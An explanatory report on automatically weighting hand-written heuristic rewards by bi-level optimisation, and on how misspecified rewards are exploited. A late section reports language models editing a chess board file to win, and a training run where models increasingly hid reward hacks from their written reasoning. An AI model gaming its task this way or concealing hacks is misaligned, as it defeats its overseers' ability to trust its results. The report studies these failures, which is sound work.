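# Combining hand-written heuristic rewards by bi-level optimisation, and the risks of reward misspecification

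## Task criteria, heuristic rewards and the two-level problem

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Somebody has to write the rule that computes the reward, and in robotics that rule is often a sum of several terms, each multiplied by a weight. Methods for bi-level optimisation of heuristic rewards set these weights automatically. An inner loop trains the agent on the weighted sum. An outer loop measures how well the trained agent does the actual task and changes the weights, and the agent then trains further with the new weights. The idea dates from about 2009, and much of the recent work concerns simulated robots.

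### A robot that must cover two metres

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical task in which a robot must travel 2 metres within 10 seconds while keeping its torque, the turning force at the joints, below a safety limit of 45 newton-metres (Nm). These conditions define the task criterion, the measure of success the designer cares about. The criterion is easy to write down and check. It equals 1 if the robot met all the conditions and 0 otherwise.

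The score is also hard to learn from. An untrained robot tries slightly different movements but keeps falling over and scoring 0. A fall after 1.9 metres scores the same as a fall on the starting line, so the robot can't tell from the score that one attempt was nearly right.

Designers get round this with heuristic rewards, which at every step add or subtract reward for things that ought to help, such as adding it for speed and subtracting it for torque. These heuristics conflict, because running faster takes more torque and standing still is the surest way to use little. Each one therefore needs a weight, and good weights are hard to guess. For one simulated robot dog, Xie and colleagues list hand-tuned weights that range in size from 2.5 for the penalty on tilting the body to 0.0002 for joint torque and 0.00000025 for joint acceleration. Part of that spread comes from the units, since squared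 accelerations are large numbers, but the designer still has to find the values.

The designer usually finds the weights by training a policy, watching it, changing a weight and training again. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) calls this "a semi-blind manual process". The designer stops at the first acceptable behaviour after trying only a few weightings, and so may miss a much better one. Behaviour also need not change in proportion to the weights. For example, doubling the weight on power output in a power plant need not double the power. The guide illustrates what manual tuning can miss with two studies on engaging a wet clutch quickly and smoothly. The first used a single hand-made reward and got acceptable results, and the second tried several ways of combining the aims and found some better policies.

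### States, policies and returns

At each time step the agent is in a state $s$ (for the robot, its joint angles, speeds and position) and takes an action $a$ (the commands to its motors). A policy $\pi_\theta$ is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The symbol $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers, typically the weights of a neural network, which have nothing to do with the reward weights. The discounted return is the sum of all rewards from an attempt, with later ones counting for less:

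$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many attempts. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

Most of the methods in this field improve the policy by following a policy gradient, the direction in which to nudge $\theta$ so that the return goes up. In the simple form that Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, work from, it is

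$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\,G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big]$$

where $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards. In words: make each action the agent took more likely, in proportion to how much reward followed it. The formula also makes the robot's difficulty plain. If no attempt has ever succeeded, every $G_t$ is zero, the whole expression is zero, and the policy does not move.

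A reward of that kind, zero for most states and actions, is called sparse, while one that gives feedback at most steps is called dense. A dense reward is not necessarily useful. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) point out in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that a reward of −1 at every step short of the goal is maximally dense but gives no information about where the goal is.

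A dense reward can also be informative and still be wrong. Any heuristic is a measurable proxy for what the designer wants, and reward misspecification is the mismatch that arises because the best policy under the written reward may not be the best by the designer's standard. Gupta and colleagues use a narrower definition that a program can work with, in which a heuristic is misspecified if the best policy for the task reward plus the heuristic may not be the best for the task reward alone.

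### The problem in two levels

Write $R_{\text{task}}$ for the reward that encodes the task criterion and $R_{h_1},\dots,R_{h_n}$ for the heuristic rewards. The combined reward is their weighted sum:

$$R_w(s,a)=w(s)\cdot\big(R_{\text{task}},R_{h_1},\dots,R_{h_n}\big)(s,a)$$

There are $n+1$ weights. They may be fixed numbers, or they may depend on the state, as the notation $w(s)$ allows, so that speed could count for more at the start of the run than near the end. The inner loop looks for the policy with the highest combined return:

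$$\theta^*(w)=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R_w(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The outer loop looks for the weights whose resulting policy does best on the task reward alone:

$$\max_w\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta^*(w)}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R_{\text{task}}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The weights affect the outer objective only through the policy they produce, so changing them without changing the robot's behaviour does not improve that objective.

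Suppose, for example, that the robot can learn only three behaviours, one of which, sprinting, breaks the torque limit. The table below gives invented totals for one attempt at each behaviour, ignoring discounting. The last three columns give the combined return for three choices of weights on task, speed and torque, in that order.

| Behaviour | Task | Speed | Torque penalty | Weights 1, 1, 1 | Weights 1, 1, 0.1 | Weights 1, 0.2, 1 |
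|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Walk | 1 | 4 | −3 | 2 | 4.7 | −1.2 |
| Sprint | 0 | 10 | −12 | −2 | 8.8 | −10 |

With equal weights, the inner loop converges to walking, and the outer loop records a success. Reducing the torque weight to 0.1 makes sprinting the best policy, while reducing the speed weight to 0.2 instead makes standing still the best policy. Both policies score 0 on the task, regardless of their combined reward.

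If the weights and the policy were chosen together to maximise the combined return, the weights would shift towards whichever rewards are easiest to obtain. Suppose each weight in the table can range from 0 to 1. The highest possible combined return is 10, which requires full weight on speed, none on torque, and a robot that sprints. Walking can never return more than 5, so the optimiser would choose sprinting, and the robot would fail the task every time. If the weights had no upper limit, the optimiser could raise the return further by multiplying the speed weight by a thousand. The purpose of the second level is to judge the weights by an outer score that the weights cannot alter. Gupta and colleagues therefore describe the arrangement as a safeguard, because the outer loop can reduce a heuristic's weight to zero if that heuristic leads to bad policies.

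In the formal problem, however, the heuristics are never needed. With weight 1 on the task reward and 0 on every heuristic, the combined reward is the task reward, so a perfect inner loop would find the best possible policy for the task, and no other weights could beat it. The heuristics matter because a real learner, meaning the inner loop's reinforcement-learning algorithm and its settings, is imperfect and may never reach a first success. Gupta and colleagues therefore replace the $\arg\max$ with the output of whatever algorithm the designer is running. They also add a term to the outer objective that favours rewards from which a policy can learn without looking far ahead, because otherwise ignoring the heuristics altogether would count as a solution.

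A smaller gap is that policies can tie in the inner loop. If all the weights are zero, every policy is equally good there, and the outer score depends on which one the learner returns. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the condition that rules this out, which is that either the best inner policy is unique or all the tied ones do equally well on the task.

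### From optimal rewards to learned weights

A limited agent may do better with a reward that differs from the designer's own goal. This idea is older than any of these methods. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) first stated it clearly in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, where they asked which reward function evolution would build into an animal. They defined the optimal reward as the one that leads a given learning agent to the highest fitness over its lifetime, across a range of environments.

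In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised its fitness, but it could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions. Many outperformed the best one based only on fitness, and all of those included a penalty for being thirsty. This penalty was in effect a heuristic reward, and its weight mattered. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04, on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1. Some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent drank when it should have been eating.

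*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment by the same group (Singh, Lewis and colleagues), gives a guarantee that carries over to the two-level problem. As long as the plain fitness-based reward is among the candidates, the optimal reward can never do worse than it. This is true by definition, but it applies only to the best reward in the set, which a search may not find.

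Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that an agent can benefit from a reward that differs from the designer's goal because the agent is limited, and that the benefit should vanish without those limits. They tested this on a simulated bird hunting for worms in three corridors. They rewarded the bird for eating and added a bonus for actions it had not tried recently in the same place. The bonus helped birds that could plan only a few moves ahead. It did not help a bird that could plan eight moves, which was enough to reach any worm, or a bird that could not plan at all. In a second version, the bird could not see the worm until it stood on it. When rewarded only for eating, it caught about one worm every 116,000 steps, far worse than moving at random. With the best mixture of the two rewards, it caught about one every 13 steps. That mixture put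 a weight of only 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on the bonus, even though the designer cared only about worms.

These experiments found good rewards by brute-force search, which becomes impractical as the number of weights grows. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis instead adjusted the reward in small steps, each estimated to improve the agent's performance. They could do this because a planning agent derives its behaviour from its reward by a fixed calculation, so the effect of a change in the reward can be worked out. Their method adjusted the reward while the agent was running, but it only worked for agents that plan with a model of the world. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) asked whether searching for a better reward was worth the computing time, which the agent might have spent on deeper planning. In their tests, which included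 the board game Othello, splitting the time between the two was worthwhile. The question matters more for the robot, because a fair test of one set of weights can take a whole training run.

In 2018, Zheng and colleagues extended the gradient approach to agents that learn a policy. Their agent trains on the sum of the task reward and a second reward produced by a neural network, which is trained to increase only the task reward. This improved results on most of the games and simulated robots they tried. They still had to tune the weight of the learned reward relative to the task reward by hand, trying six values on the Atari games.

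That work learns the extra reward from scratch. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the approach this report covers, in which the designer supplies the heuristic and the outer loop learns only how heavily to weight it in each state and action. An earlier method also learned weights for several heuristics, but it assumed they were all helpful and made the weights sum to one. Hu and colleagues dropped both conditions, so a weight can fall to zero or turn negative. Gupta and colleagues let the outer loop adjust the discount factor as well. In December 2025, Xie and colleagues handled up to nine heuristics at once and added a way to jump to new weights when the outer loop gets stuck.

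The approach has since spread a little. *InterReal* (2026), which teaches robots to handle objects by imitating recorded motion, uses a second reinforcement-learning agent as its outer loop to adjust the reward weights. The outer loop's criterion is how closely the robot tracks the recording, which shows that a task criterion need not be sparse. In the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) counts twelve families of methods for rewards that adapt during training, and puts bi-level methods in only one of them.

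### Not the same as multi-objective reinforcement learning

Multi-objective reinforcement learning also deals with several rewards and the weights between them, but its objectives are ends in themselves. The operator of a reservoir, for example, wants electricity, irrigation and flood protection, and cannot maximise all three at once. One common kind of multi-objective method therefore produces a set of policies called the Pareto front, in which no policy can improve on one objective without losing on another, and a person chooses from that set. Hayes and colleagues think leaving this choice to a person matters for more than efficiency, because an engineer who fixes the weights beforehand makes a choice that, for a reservoir, belongs to the government.

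In the two-level problem, the heuristics are only a means of meeting the task criterion, and the outer loop keeps whichever mixture meets it, so nobody chooses between speed and torque at the end. Xie and colleagues say that multi-objective methods assume someone will supply the right weights, whereas theirs is meant to find them. But the trade-off remains. A gait that peaks at 44 Nm gets the same score from the outer loop as one that peaks at 20 Nm, even if the second would spare the motors years of wear. Whoever set the criterion's torque limit at 45 Nm made that choice in advance, perhaps without noticing.

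## How hand-written rewards misfire under strong optimisation

The robot's failures in the table came from the weights alone. Speed, torque and the task were all sensible things to reward, and the robot walked when they were weighted equally. Other hand-written rewards have faults that better weights may not fix. The same robot can illustrate four common ones.

A designer might give a robot 5 points for crossing the one-metre mark, as encouragement, and then find that it steps back and forth across the mark until time runs out, collecting the bonus each time. A smaller weight can fix this if it makes the repeated bonuses worth less than finishing, but it also gives the robot less encouragement to reach the mark.

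Terms can also be in the wrong proportion, which weights are meant to correct. For example, a low weight on the torque penalty made sprinting the best policy. Too large a penalty also does harm. When Gupta and colleagues quadrupled the torque penalty of a simulated running robot, ordinary learners trained on the plain sum of the rewards made no progress.

A term with the wrong sign or the wrong meaning is harder to correct. If the designer drops a minus sign and rewards the robot for torque, a negative weight corrects this, provided the method allows negative weights. But if the speed term measures how fast the legs swing, a robot lying on its back and kicking would score well, and no weight can make the term measure progress. The outer loop can set the weight to zero or, if weights depend on the state, keep the term only while the robot is upright, but either way the designer loses some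 of the help the term was supposed to give.

Finally, the designer may care about something that no reward term measures, such as noise. Changing the weights only rescales existing terms and cannot add a missing one. An existing term may happen to correlate with the missing one, as torque does with motor wear. But if the task criterion also omits noise, a loud robot and a quiet one get the same outer score, so the outer loop will never correct the omission.

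### The bonus in the middle of the grid

In a small grid world built by Gupta and colleagues, an agent starts in the bottom left corner. Reaching the goal in the top right corner gives a reward of 100 and ends the attempt. A heuristic reward gives the agent 50 each time it enters the centre, which lies on the way to the goal.

Some assumed numbers show what goes wrong. Take a discount factor of 0.95, and suppose the agent can step out of the centre and back in two moves, with the goal four moves past the centre. An agent that has just entered the centre can loop for ever:

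$$50+0.95^2\cdot 50+0.95^4\cdot 50+\dots=\frac{50}{1-0.9025}\approx 513$$

Or it can go on to the goal:

$$50+0.95^4\cdot 100\approx 131$$

Looping yields almost four times as much total reward as reaching the goal, because reaching the goal ends all further reward. A designer who sets 100 against 50 is comparing single rewards, but the learner is trained to maximise the total.

To see which weights would stop the looping, replace the 50 by a bonus of size $b$ and the 0.95 by any discount factor $\gamma$. Looping wins when

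$$\frac{b}{1-\gamma^2}>b+100\,\gamma^4,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad b>100\,\gamma^2(1-\gamma^2)$$

At $\gamma=0.95$ the limit is about 8.8 points, so looping is better than going to the goal if the weight on the 50-point bonus is above about 0.18. With a weight of 0.1, the bonus is worth 5 points, which is below the limit, so going to the goal is better.

A weight of 0.1 is safe for this shorter-sighted learner, but it would send a more far-sighted one round in circles. Gupta and colleagues start their inner loop with a discount factor of 0.99, which lowers the limit to about 1.95, or a weight of about 0.04. The full bonus is unsafe at any discount factor, because the limit never rises above 25.

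Giving the bonus only on the first visit would fix the problem at any weight, but that means rewriting the reward. Even a weight that depends on the state can't fix it unless the state records whether the agent has already been to the centre. Potential-based shaping also fixes the problem by rewriting the reward. It sets bonuses so that the agent gains nothing by going in a circle.

The formula describes the best policy, but a learner still has to find it. A weak learner that seldom gets back to the centre may never discover the loop. If it happens to reach the goal by way of the centre, the bonus will appear to work. A stronger learner will find the loop, and in a grid this small even a simple method can do so. Gupta and colleagues report that REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient methods, learned to circle the centre when trained on the plain sum, collecting a large bonus but failing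 the task. Their outer optimisation loop turned the bonus into a penalty.

### Rewards that suit one learner

If a change of discount factor can make a safe weight unsafe, a reward that works well with one learner may work badly with another. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured the extent of this problem in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They used a version of Singh, Lewis and Barto's grid with food and water, in which the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. Each attempt lasted 200 steps, and the task criterion counted the steps on which the agent was not hungry. Each reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and each number could take nine values. Removing the rewards that were plainly wrong left 5,196 to try.

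They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much return each action leads to, then repeated this with other settings. The rankings of the rewards hardly agreed between settings, although they should have if some rewards were simply better than others. Kendall's tau, a measure that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.07 between the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. It was no higher than 0.12 for any change of discount factor or learning rate (the size of each adjustment the learner makes).

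One of the most extreme rewards gave agents 0.1 points when they were neither hungry nor thirsty and took away 1 point otherwise. Booth and colleagues repeated this case a thousand times. Over all of training, agents averaged between 87,000 and 102,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, and between 5,000 and 20,000 when it was 0.99.

Changing the algorithm made as much difference. The correlations between four algorithms' rankings of 107 hand-written rewards ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward, the agent spent 232,055 steps without hunger when trained with the DDQN algorithm but only 107 with A2C. Thirty more runs narrowed that gap but did not close it. For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the task reward with no heuristics.

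Ten runs are a noisy basis for ranking thousands of rewards, so chance must explain some of the disagreement. The score also covers all of training, so it favours rewards that an agent learns from quickly, even if others lead to equally good policies in the end. The thousand-run repeats show that the extreme cases are real, but not how common they are, and all the results come from one toy world. Still, Booth and colleagues can fairly call the problem overfitting, because someone who picks a reward by trying it on one learner may be fitting it to that learner's quirks.

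### How thirty designers went about it

Most practitioners tune their rewards by hand. The claim that over 90 per cent do so comes from a small survey by Booth and colleagues, in which 22 of 24 respondents had refined their latest reward function by trial and error. The respondents came from the research divisions of two large companies and from two American universities, and all had designed a reward in the past year, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. The question covered the whole reward function, including the choice of terms as well as their weights. Most respondents judged a reward by watching the trained agent, and seven had seen their agent exploit a loophole.

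Booth and colleagues then observed 30 people, who each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the food-and-water task. They called the participants experts, though having taken a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. The group included 17 PhD students and 7 advanced undergraduates. The designers of the ten best agents earned an extra $10. The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 used a four-by-four one.

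Although every available algorithm could learn from the task reward alone, 97 per cent of the participants added heuristics. On average, participants tried about four different rewards each.

Booth and colleagues checked the results by computing the best policy under each submitted reward and comparing its task score with that of the best policy for the task reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed with food and water in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed with food and water in opposite corners. The other 16 would make even a perfect learner fail in some layouts.

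The paper also reports that 15 of 22 experts (68 per cent) overfitted their rewards to their algorithm or settings. These 22 had all tried several rewards, and their final ones worked at least in the easier layouts. Booth and colleagues counted a participant as overfitting if an earlier reward beat the final one by a wide margin under at least one of three standard algorithms. One person tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN, then submitted another that scored 1,031.

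They trace most of the invalid rewards to the way participants chose the numbers. Of the participants, 83 per cent ranked the agent's conditions by how good it was to be in each, and assigned rewards in that order. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for neither. A learner maximises the sum of its rewards, so it matters how often the agent can collect each one, even when the ranking looks sensible. Here, an agent can collect 0.3 at every step by standing at the water and drinking while it stays hungry.

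If the food is nine steps away, the greatest distance on the small grid, and the agent happens not to get thirsty on the way, it receives 0.3 on each of nine steps out, 1 for each of about ten meals before thirst returns, and −1 on each of nine steps back. Ignoring discounting, the total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 a step. Drinking gives more than twice as much per step, so the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and never eat. The fault is the same as in the grid with the centre bonus, though here the amount looks too small to matter.

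Only 30 per cent of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them said it was a mistake to give a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would stay at the water instead of looking for food. But the reward function this person submitted gave 0.5 for that condition, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

### Larger networks and sudden drops

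Booth and colleagues compared different learners but did not vary their strength. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the classic experiment on strength in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They defined optimisation power as the range of policies a learner can effectively search, and increased it mainly by enlarging the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. As a check, they also tried longer training, finer control of actions and more accurate observations.

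In four simulated environments they trained agents on a flawed proxy and scored them on a "true reward" that the researchers had also written, as a stand-in for what a designer would want. There were nine proxies in all:

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the drop sharp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
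| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic policy | Penalty on health costs too small | No | No |
| Epidemic policy | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (a video game) | Weight on smooth flying too small | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting in place of game score | No | No |
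| Insulin dosing | Health risk in place of cost to the patient | Yes | No |

The clearest example is the traffic task in which the reward is average speed. The learner controls some self-driving cars that must join a busy highway from a ramp. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size learned to stop their cars on the ramp. This raised average speed because the highway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to make room. Average commuting time also rose because the people on the ramp were stuck.

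In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restriction low. This is arguably good policy, but it counts as a failure because the true reward also includes the political cost of restricting people who can't yet see a reason for it. The insulin result also depends on the choice of true reward. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin, and treatment cost more overall, with insulin priced at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the patient would rather be safer or spend less.

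Badly chosen weights did the least harm. As networks grew, true reward fell for only one of the four proxies with no other flaw, compared with four of the five remaining proxies. This is a drawback for a method that adjusts weights, because the flaws it can repair most fully were the mildest here. But nine cases are few, and the count depends on how optimisation is made stronger. With the Riverraid proxy that gave smooth flying too little weight, larger networks did no harm, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

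Pan and colleagues found that proxy and true reward were usually positively correlated, even among attempts by fully trained agents, yet the agents still exploited the gap. A heuristic that correlates with success in the behaviour seen so far can therefore still fail under a stronger learner. Small-scale trials also gave little warning, because in four of the five declines, behaviour changed suddenly at some network size. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network, but every detector they tabulated scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, where guessing scores 50.

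An outer loop that scored policies on the true reward would have detected all of these drops. Pan and colleagues were worried about cases where nobody can observe the true reward often enough to do that, or at all.

Their agents were tiny by 2026 standards, and newer evidence comes largely from language models. Palisade Research, a safety organisation, told several models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports the results from the August 2025 version of the study. OpenAI's o1-preview attempted to hack the game's environment in 36 per cent of 123 runs. The later o3 hacked it in 88 per cent of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and never won a normal game. The instruction was to win, with no condition that the win be fair, so this is another example of the missing-term fault.

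The rise from 36 to 88 per cent fits the pattern Pan and colleagues found, but it is weaker evidence. The two models differ in much more than strength, and the instruction to win was not the reward OpenAI had trained them on.

Training can also make such behaviour harder to see. Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that Google analysed to estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning. Words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent rarer during the run, while the proportion of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

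## Choosing the task criterion, the heuristics and the range of weights

Bi-level weighting automates only the choice of how large each weight should be. Before the search starts, the designer still has to write the task criterion, list the heuristics, set the range of allowed weights, and decide whether each weight is constant or varies with the state.

HalfCheetah, one of the simulated robots that Xie and colleagues use, is a good example because it has only two heuristics. The *Half Cheetah* page in the manual for Gymnasium, a standard library of test environments, describes a two-dimensional robot with nine body parts and six driven joints. Each action sets a torque between −1 and 1 for each driven joint. The heuristics are forward speed and control cost, which is minus the sum of the squared torques. Xie and colleagues count an attempt as a success if the robot's final position is above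 5 and its control cost is at least −0.6 at every step. The hand-tuned weights they list are 0.4 for speed and 1 for control cost.

### The criterion

Each attempt in this study lasts 100 steps, or five seconds at Gymnasium's default of 0.05 seconds a step, so the robot must average about one metre a second. A pass-or-fail criterion like this is easy to discuss with people who know the job but not reinforcement learning, because it uses distances and torques, which they understand, instead of weights. Designers also don't have to decide how many metres a unit of torque is worth, since the robot must meet both conditions.

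A graded criterion gives the outer loop more information because it rewards partial success, but the designer must decide whether to include the trade-off between speed and torque in it. Gupta and colleagues use forward movement alone as the task reward for HalfCheetah and control cost as the heuristic, so their outer loop favours lower torque only if that helps the robot run. Hu and colleagues use the simulator's built-in reward, which subtracts a control cost from the speed, so whoever chose the weights in that reward has already decided how much torque matters.

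If the success threshold is too strict, every policy has a success rate of 0 and the outer loop cannot distinguish good weights from bad ones. If it is too loose, almost any weights give a high success rate and the search stops at the first ones it tries. Conditions that must hold at every step are stricter than they look. Suppose the robot stays within the torque limit on 99 per cent of steps, and that steps are independent. It completes 100 steps without a violation only $0.99^{100}\approx 37$ per cent of the time. To pass 90 per cent of such attempts, it must stay within the limit on about 99.9 per cent of steps.

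The choice of units can also make a condition meaningless. If the control cost is the plain sum of squares, as Xie and colleagues write it, then −0.6 is a tight limit. With equal torque on all six joints, each could use only about 32 per cent of its maximum. But Gymnasium multiplies the sum by 0.1 before reporting it, so full torque on all six joints gives exactly −0.6. The limit then rules out nothing, and success only requires travelling 5 metres.

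The same doubt applies to Hopper, a one-legged robot whose control cost must stay above −0.004. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Hopper*, the manual page for a version of this robot with separate rewards, lists three torques between −1 and 1. If the cost is a plain sum of squared torques, the limit would hold each joint to about 4 per cent of full torque. That is hard to believe, because the hand-tuned reward barely discourages torque and the policy trained on it passes the criterion. With the factor of 0.001 that Gymnasium applies by default, the cost can never fall below −0.003, so again every policy would meet the condition. With the factor of 0.002 that Xie and colleagues list, the condition would allow a sum of squares of up to 2 out of a possible 3, a mild limit. A designer can catch this sort of mistake quickly by running a policy that ought to fail, such as one that applies full torque throughout,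 and checking that it does.

For some tasks, nobody can write a satisfactory criterion. Booth and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, which could assume a known measure of success because the food-and-water grid has one.

### Thresholds taken from a tuned policy

To set thresholds for the simulated robots, Xie and colleagues trained a policy on the hand-tuned reward until it stopped improving, ran it many times, and recorded the minimum, maximum and mean of each quantity. They then set the criterion so that this policy would pass more than 90 per cent of the time.

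The benchmark therefore already contains an expert's weights. If the expert had put less weight on speed, the policy would probably have run more slowly and used less torque, and both thresholds would have been different. The heuristics also come from the original code, where they are the separate terms of the reward. In effect, Xie and colleagues split a finished reward into its terms, hid the weights, and used the outer loop to find weights that lead to similar behaviour.

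This is a reasonable way to test a search because it guarantees that a solution exists, so a failure can be attributed to the method. The outer loop also doesn't receive the hidden weights, only whether each attempt passed. But the test is weak evidence for the larger claim that a designer can supply just a criterion and some heuristics and skip the tuning, because nobody in the study had to write a criterion for a robot that did not yet work. The comparison with the hand-tuned reward is also uneven, because that reward scores above 90 per cent by construction, which leaves almost no room for a better method to score higher.

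Xie and colleagues remark that in practice people often set such thresholds empirically, and cite a study of flying robots. If that means training, measuring the result and moving the threshold, then the designer still relies on some trial and error, but now adjusts thresholds until the success rate looks right instead of adjusting weights until the behaviour does.

The case for the method is much stronger when the thresholds come from outside the training process. A motor has a rated torque and a delivery has a deadline, and an engineer can write both down before training. Manual tuning makes poor use of such knowledge. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 practitioners tuned the reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft, to suit a domain expert who cared most about touching down on the target pad. They had to turn that preference into weights by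 watching clips and adjusting numbers. With bi-level weighting, the expert could have written "lands on the pad" as the criterion.

### The list of heuristics

When people tune rewards by hand, they change the terms as well as the weights. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviews published rewards for self-driving cars. All eight teams that described their process had written a weighted sum, then either tuned the weights or revised the terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Bi-level weighting automates the tuning of the weights but leaves the designer to revise the terms.

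How much that matters depends on how well new weights can make up for a poor list of heuristics. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tests this on a racing game, with rewards written by a language model. The researchers took two rewards that had produced poor drivers and adjusted their weights to match a good reward as closely as possible on recorded driving. With new weights, nearly all the generated rewards, even bad ones, could correlate almost perfectly with a good one. But agents retrained with the new weights did not always drive well. One likely reason is that the recordings cover only what earlier agents did, and a newly trained agent can reach situations where the reweighted reward and the good one disagree.

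The quality of the terms also depends on who writes them. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025), heuristic rewards written by non-experts were worse than those written by experts, and PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, often failed when trained on the non-experts' rewards. Results such as those of Xie and colleagues, who used terms taken from expert code, may therefore make the method look better than it is.

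A reward term that is essential in one environment can be useless in another. Hopper's reward includes 1 point for every step the robot stays upright. The episode ends when the robot falls, so the bonus rewards staying up longer. HalfCheetah's episodes never end early, so the same bonus would add the same total to every policy, and no fixed weight on it would change which policy is best.

Gupta and colleagues partly get round a missing heuristic by adding a free term to the combined reward:

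$$R(s,a)=f(s,a)+w_1(s)\,R_{\text{task}}(s,a)+w_2(s)\,R_h(s,a)$$

The outer loop learns the function $f$ from scratch, so in principle it can supply a hint that the designer never thought of. However, this requires a much larger search, guided by the same task score.

Learned weights can help the designer revise the list of heuristics. Hu and colleagues suggest reading each weight as a measure of how good its heuristic is, so that a term with a weight near zero would be worth dropping. But a weight can also be near zero because the search is stuck, or because another term measures nearly the same thing and is weighted instead.

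### Scale

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number $c$, including the weight on the task reward, leaves the best policy unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,c\,R_w(s_t,a_t)\Big]=c\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R_w(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number scales every policy's return by that number, so the ranking of policies depends only on the ratio between the weights. HalfCheetah's weights of 0.4 and 1 therefore define the same problem as 0.2 and 0.5. The scale can still affect training. In a simple policy-gradient method, doubling the reward doubles the size of each update. Some learners also add a bonus for acting randomly, to keep the agent exploring, and that bonus counts for less when the other rewards are larger. Xie and colleagues use such a bonus for the robots they simulate in Isaac Sim but not for HalfCheetah or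 Hopper.

Only the ratios between weights matter, so a range from 0 to 1 can represent any combination of positive weights once the designer divides them all by the largest. A robot arm in the same study has hand-tuned weights of 16 for bringing a cube to its target and 0.0001 for jerky actions. Dividing both by 16 gives 1 and about 0.000006.

The range of weights affects how often a random draw lands near a combination like Hopper's hand-tuned weights, which are 1 for staying upright, 1 for speed and 0.002 for control cost. If a program draws the speed and control weights uniformly between 0 and 1, the control weight is at most 0.004 times the speed weight in about one draw in 500. Drawing on a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten is equally likely, would produce such ratios far more often. On a scale from 0.0001 to 1, a quarter of the draws for each weight would fall between 0.001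 and 0.01. However, a logarithmic scale excludes zero and negative weights, so the search can't switch a heuristic off completely.

A rare region is a problem only if it contains all the good weights, and for Hopper it probably doesn't. At each step, full torque on all three joints subtracts 0.006 points at the hand-tuned weight and 0.3 points at a weight fifty times larger, while staying upright earns 1 point in either case. Xie and colleagues describe Hopper as a simpler task in which many weights do well.

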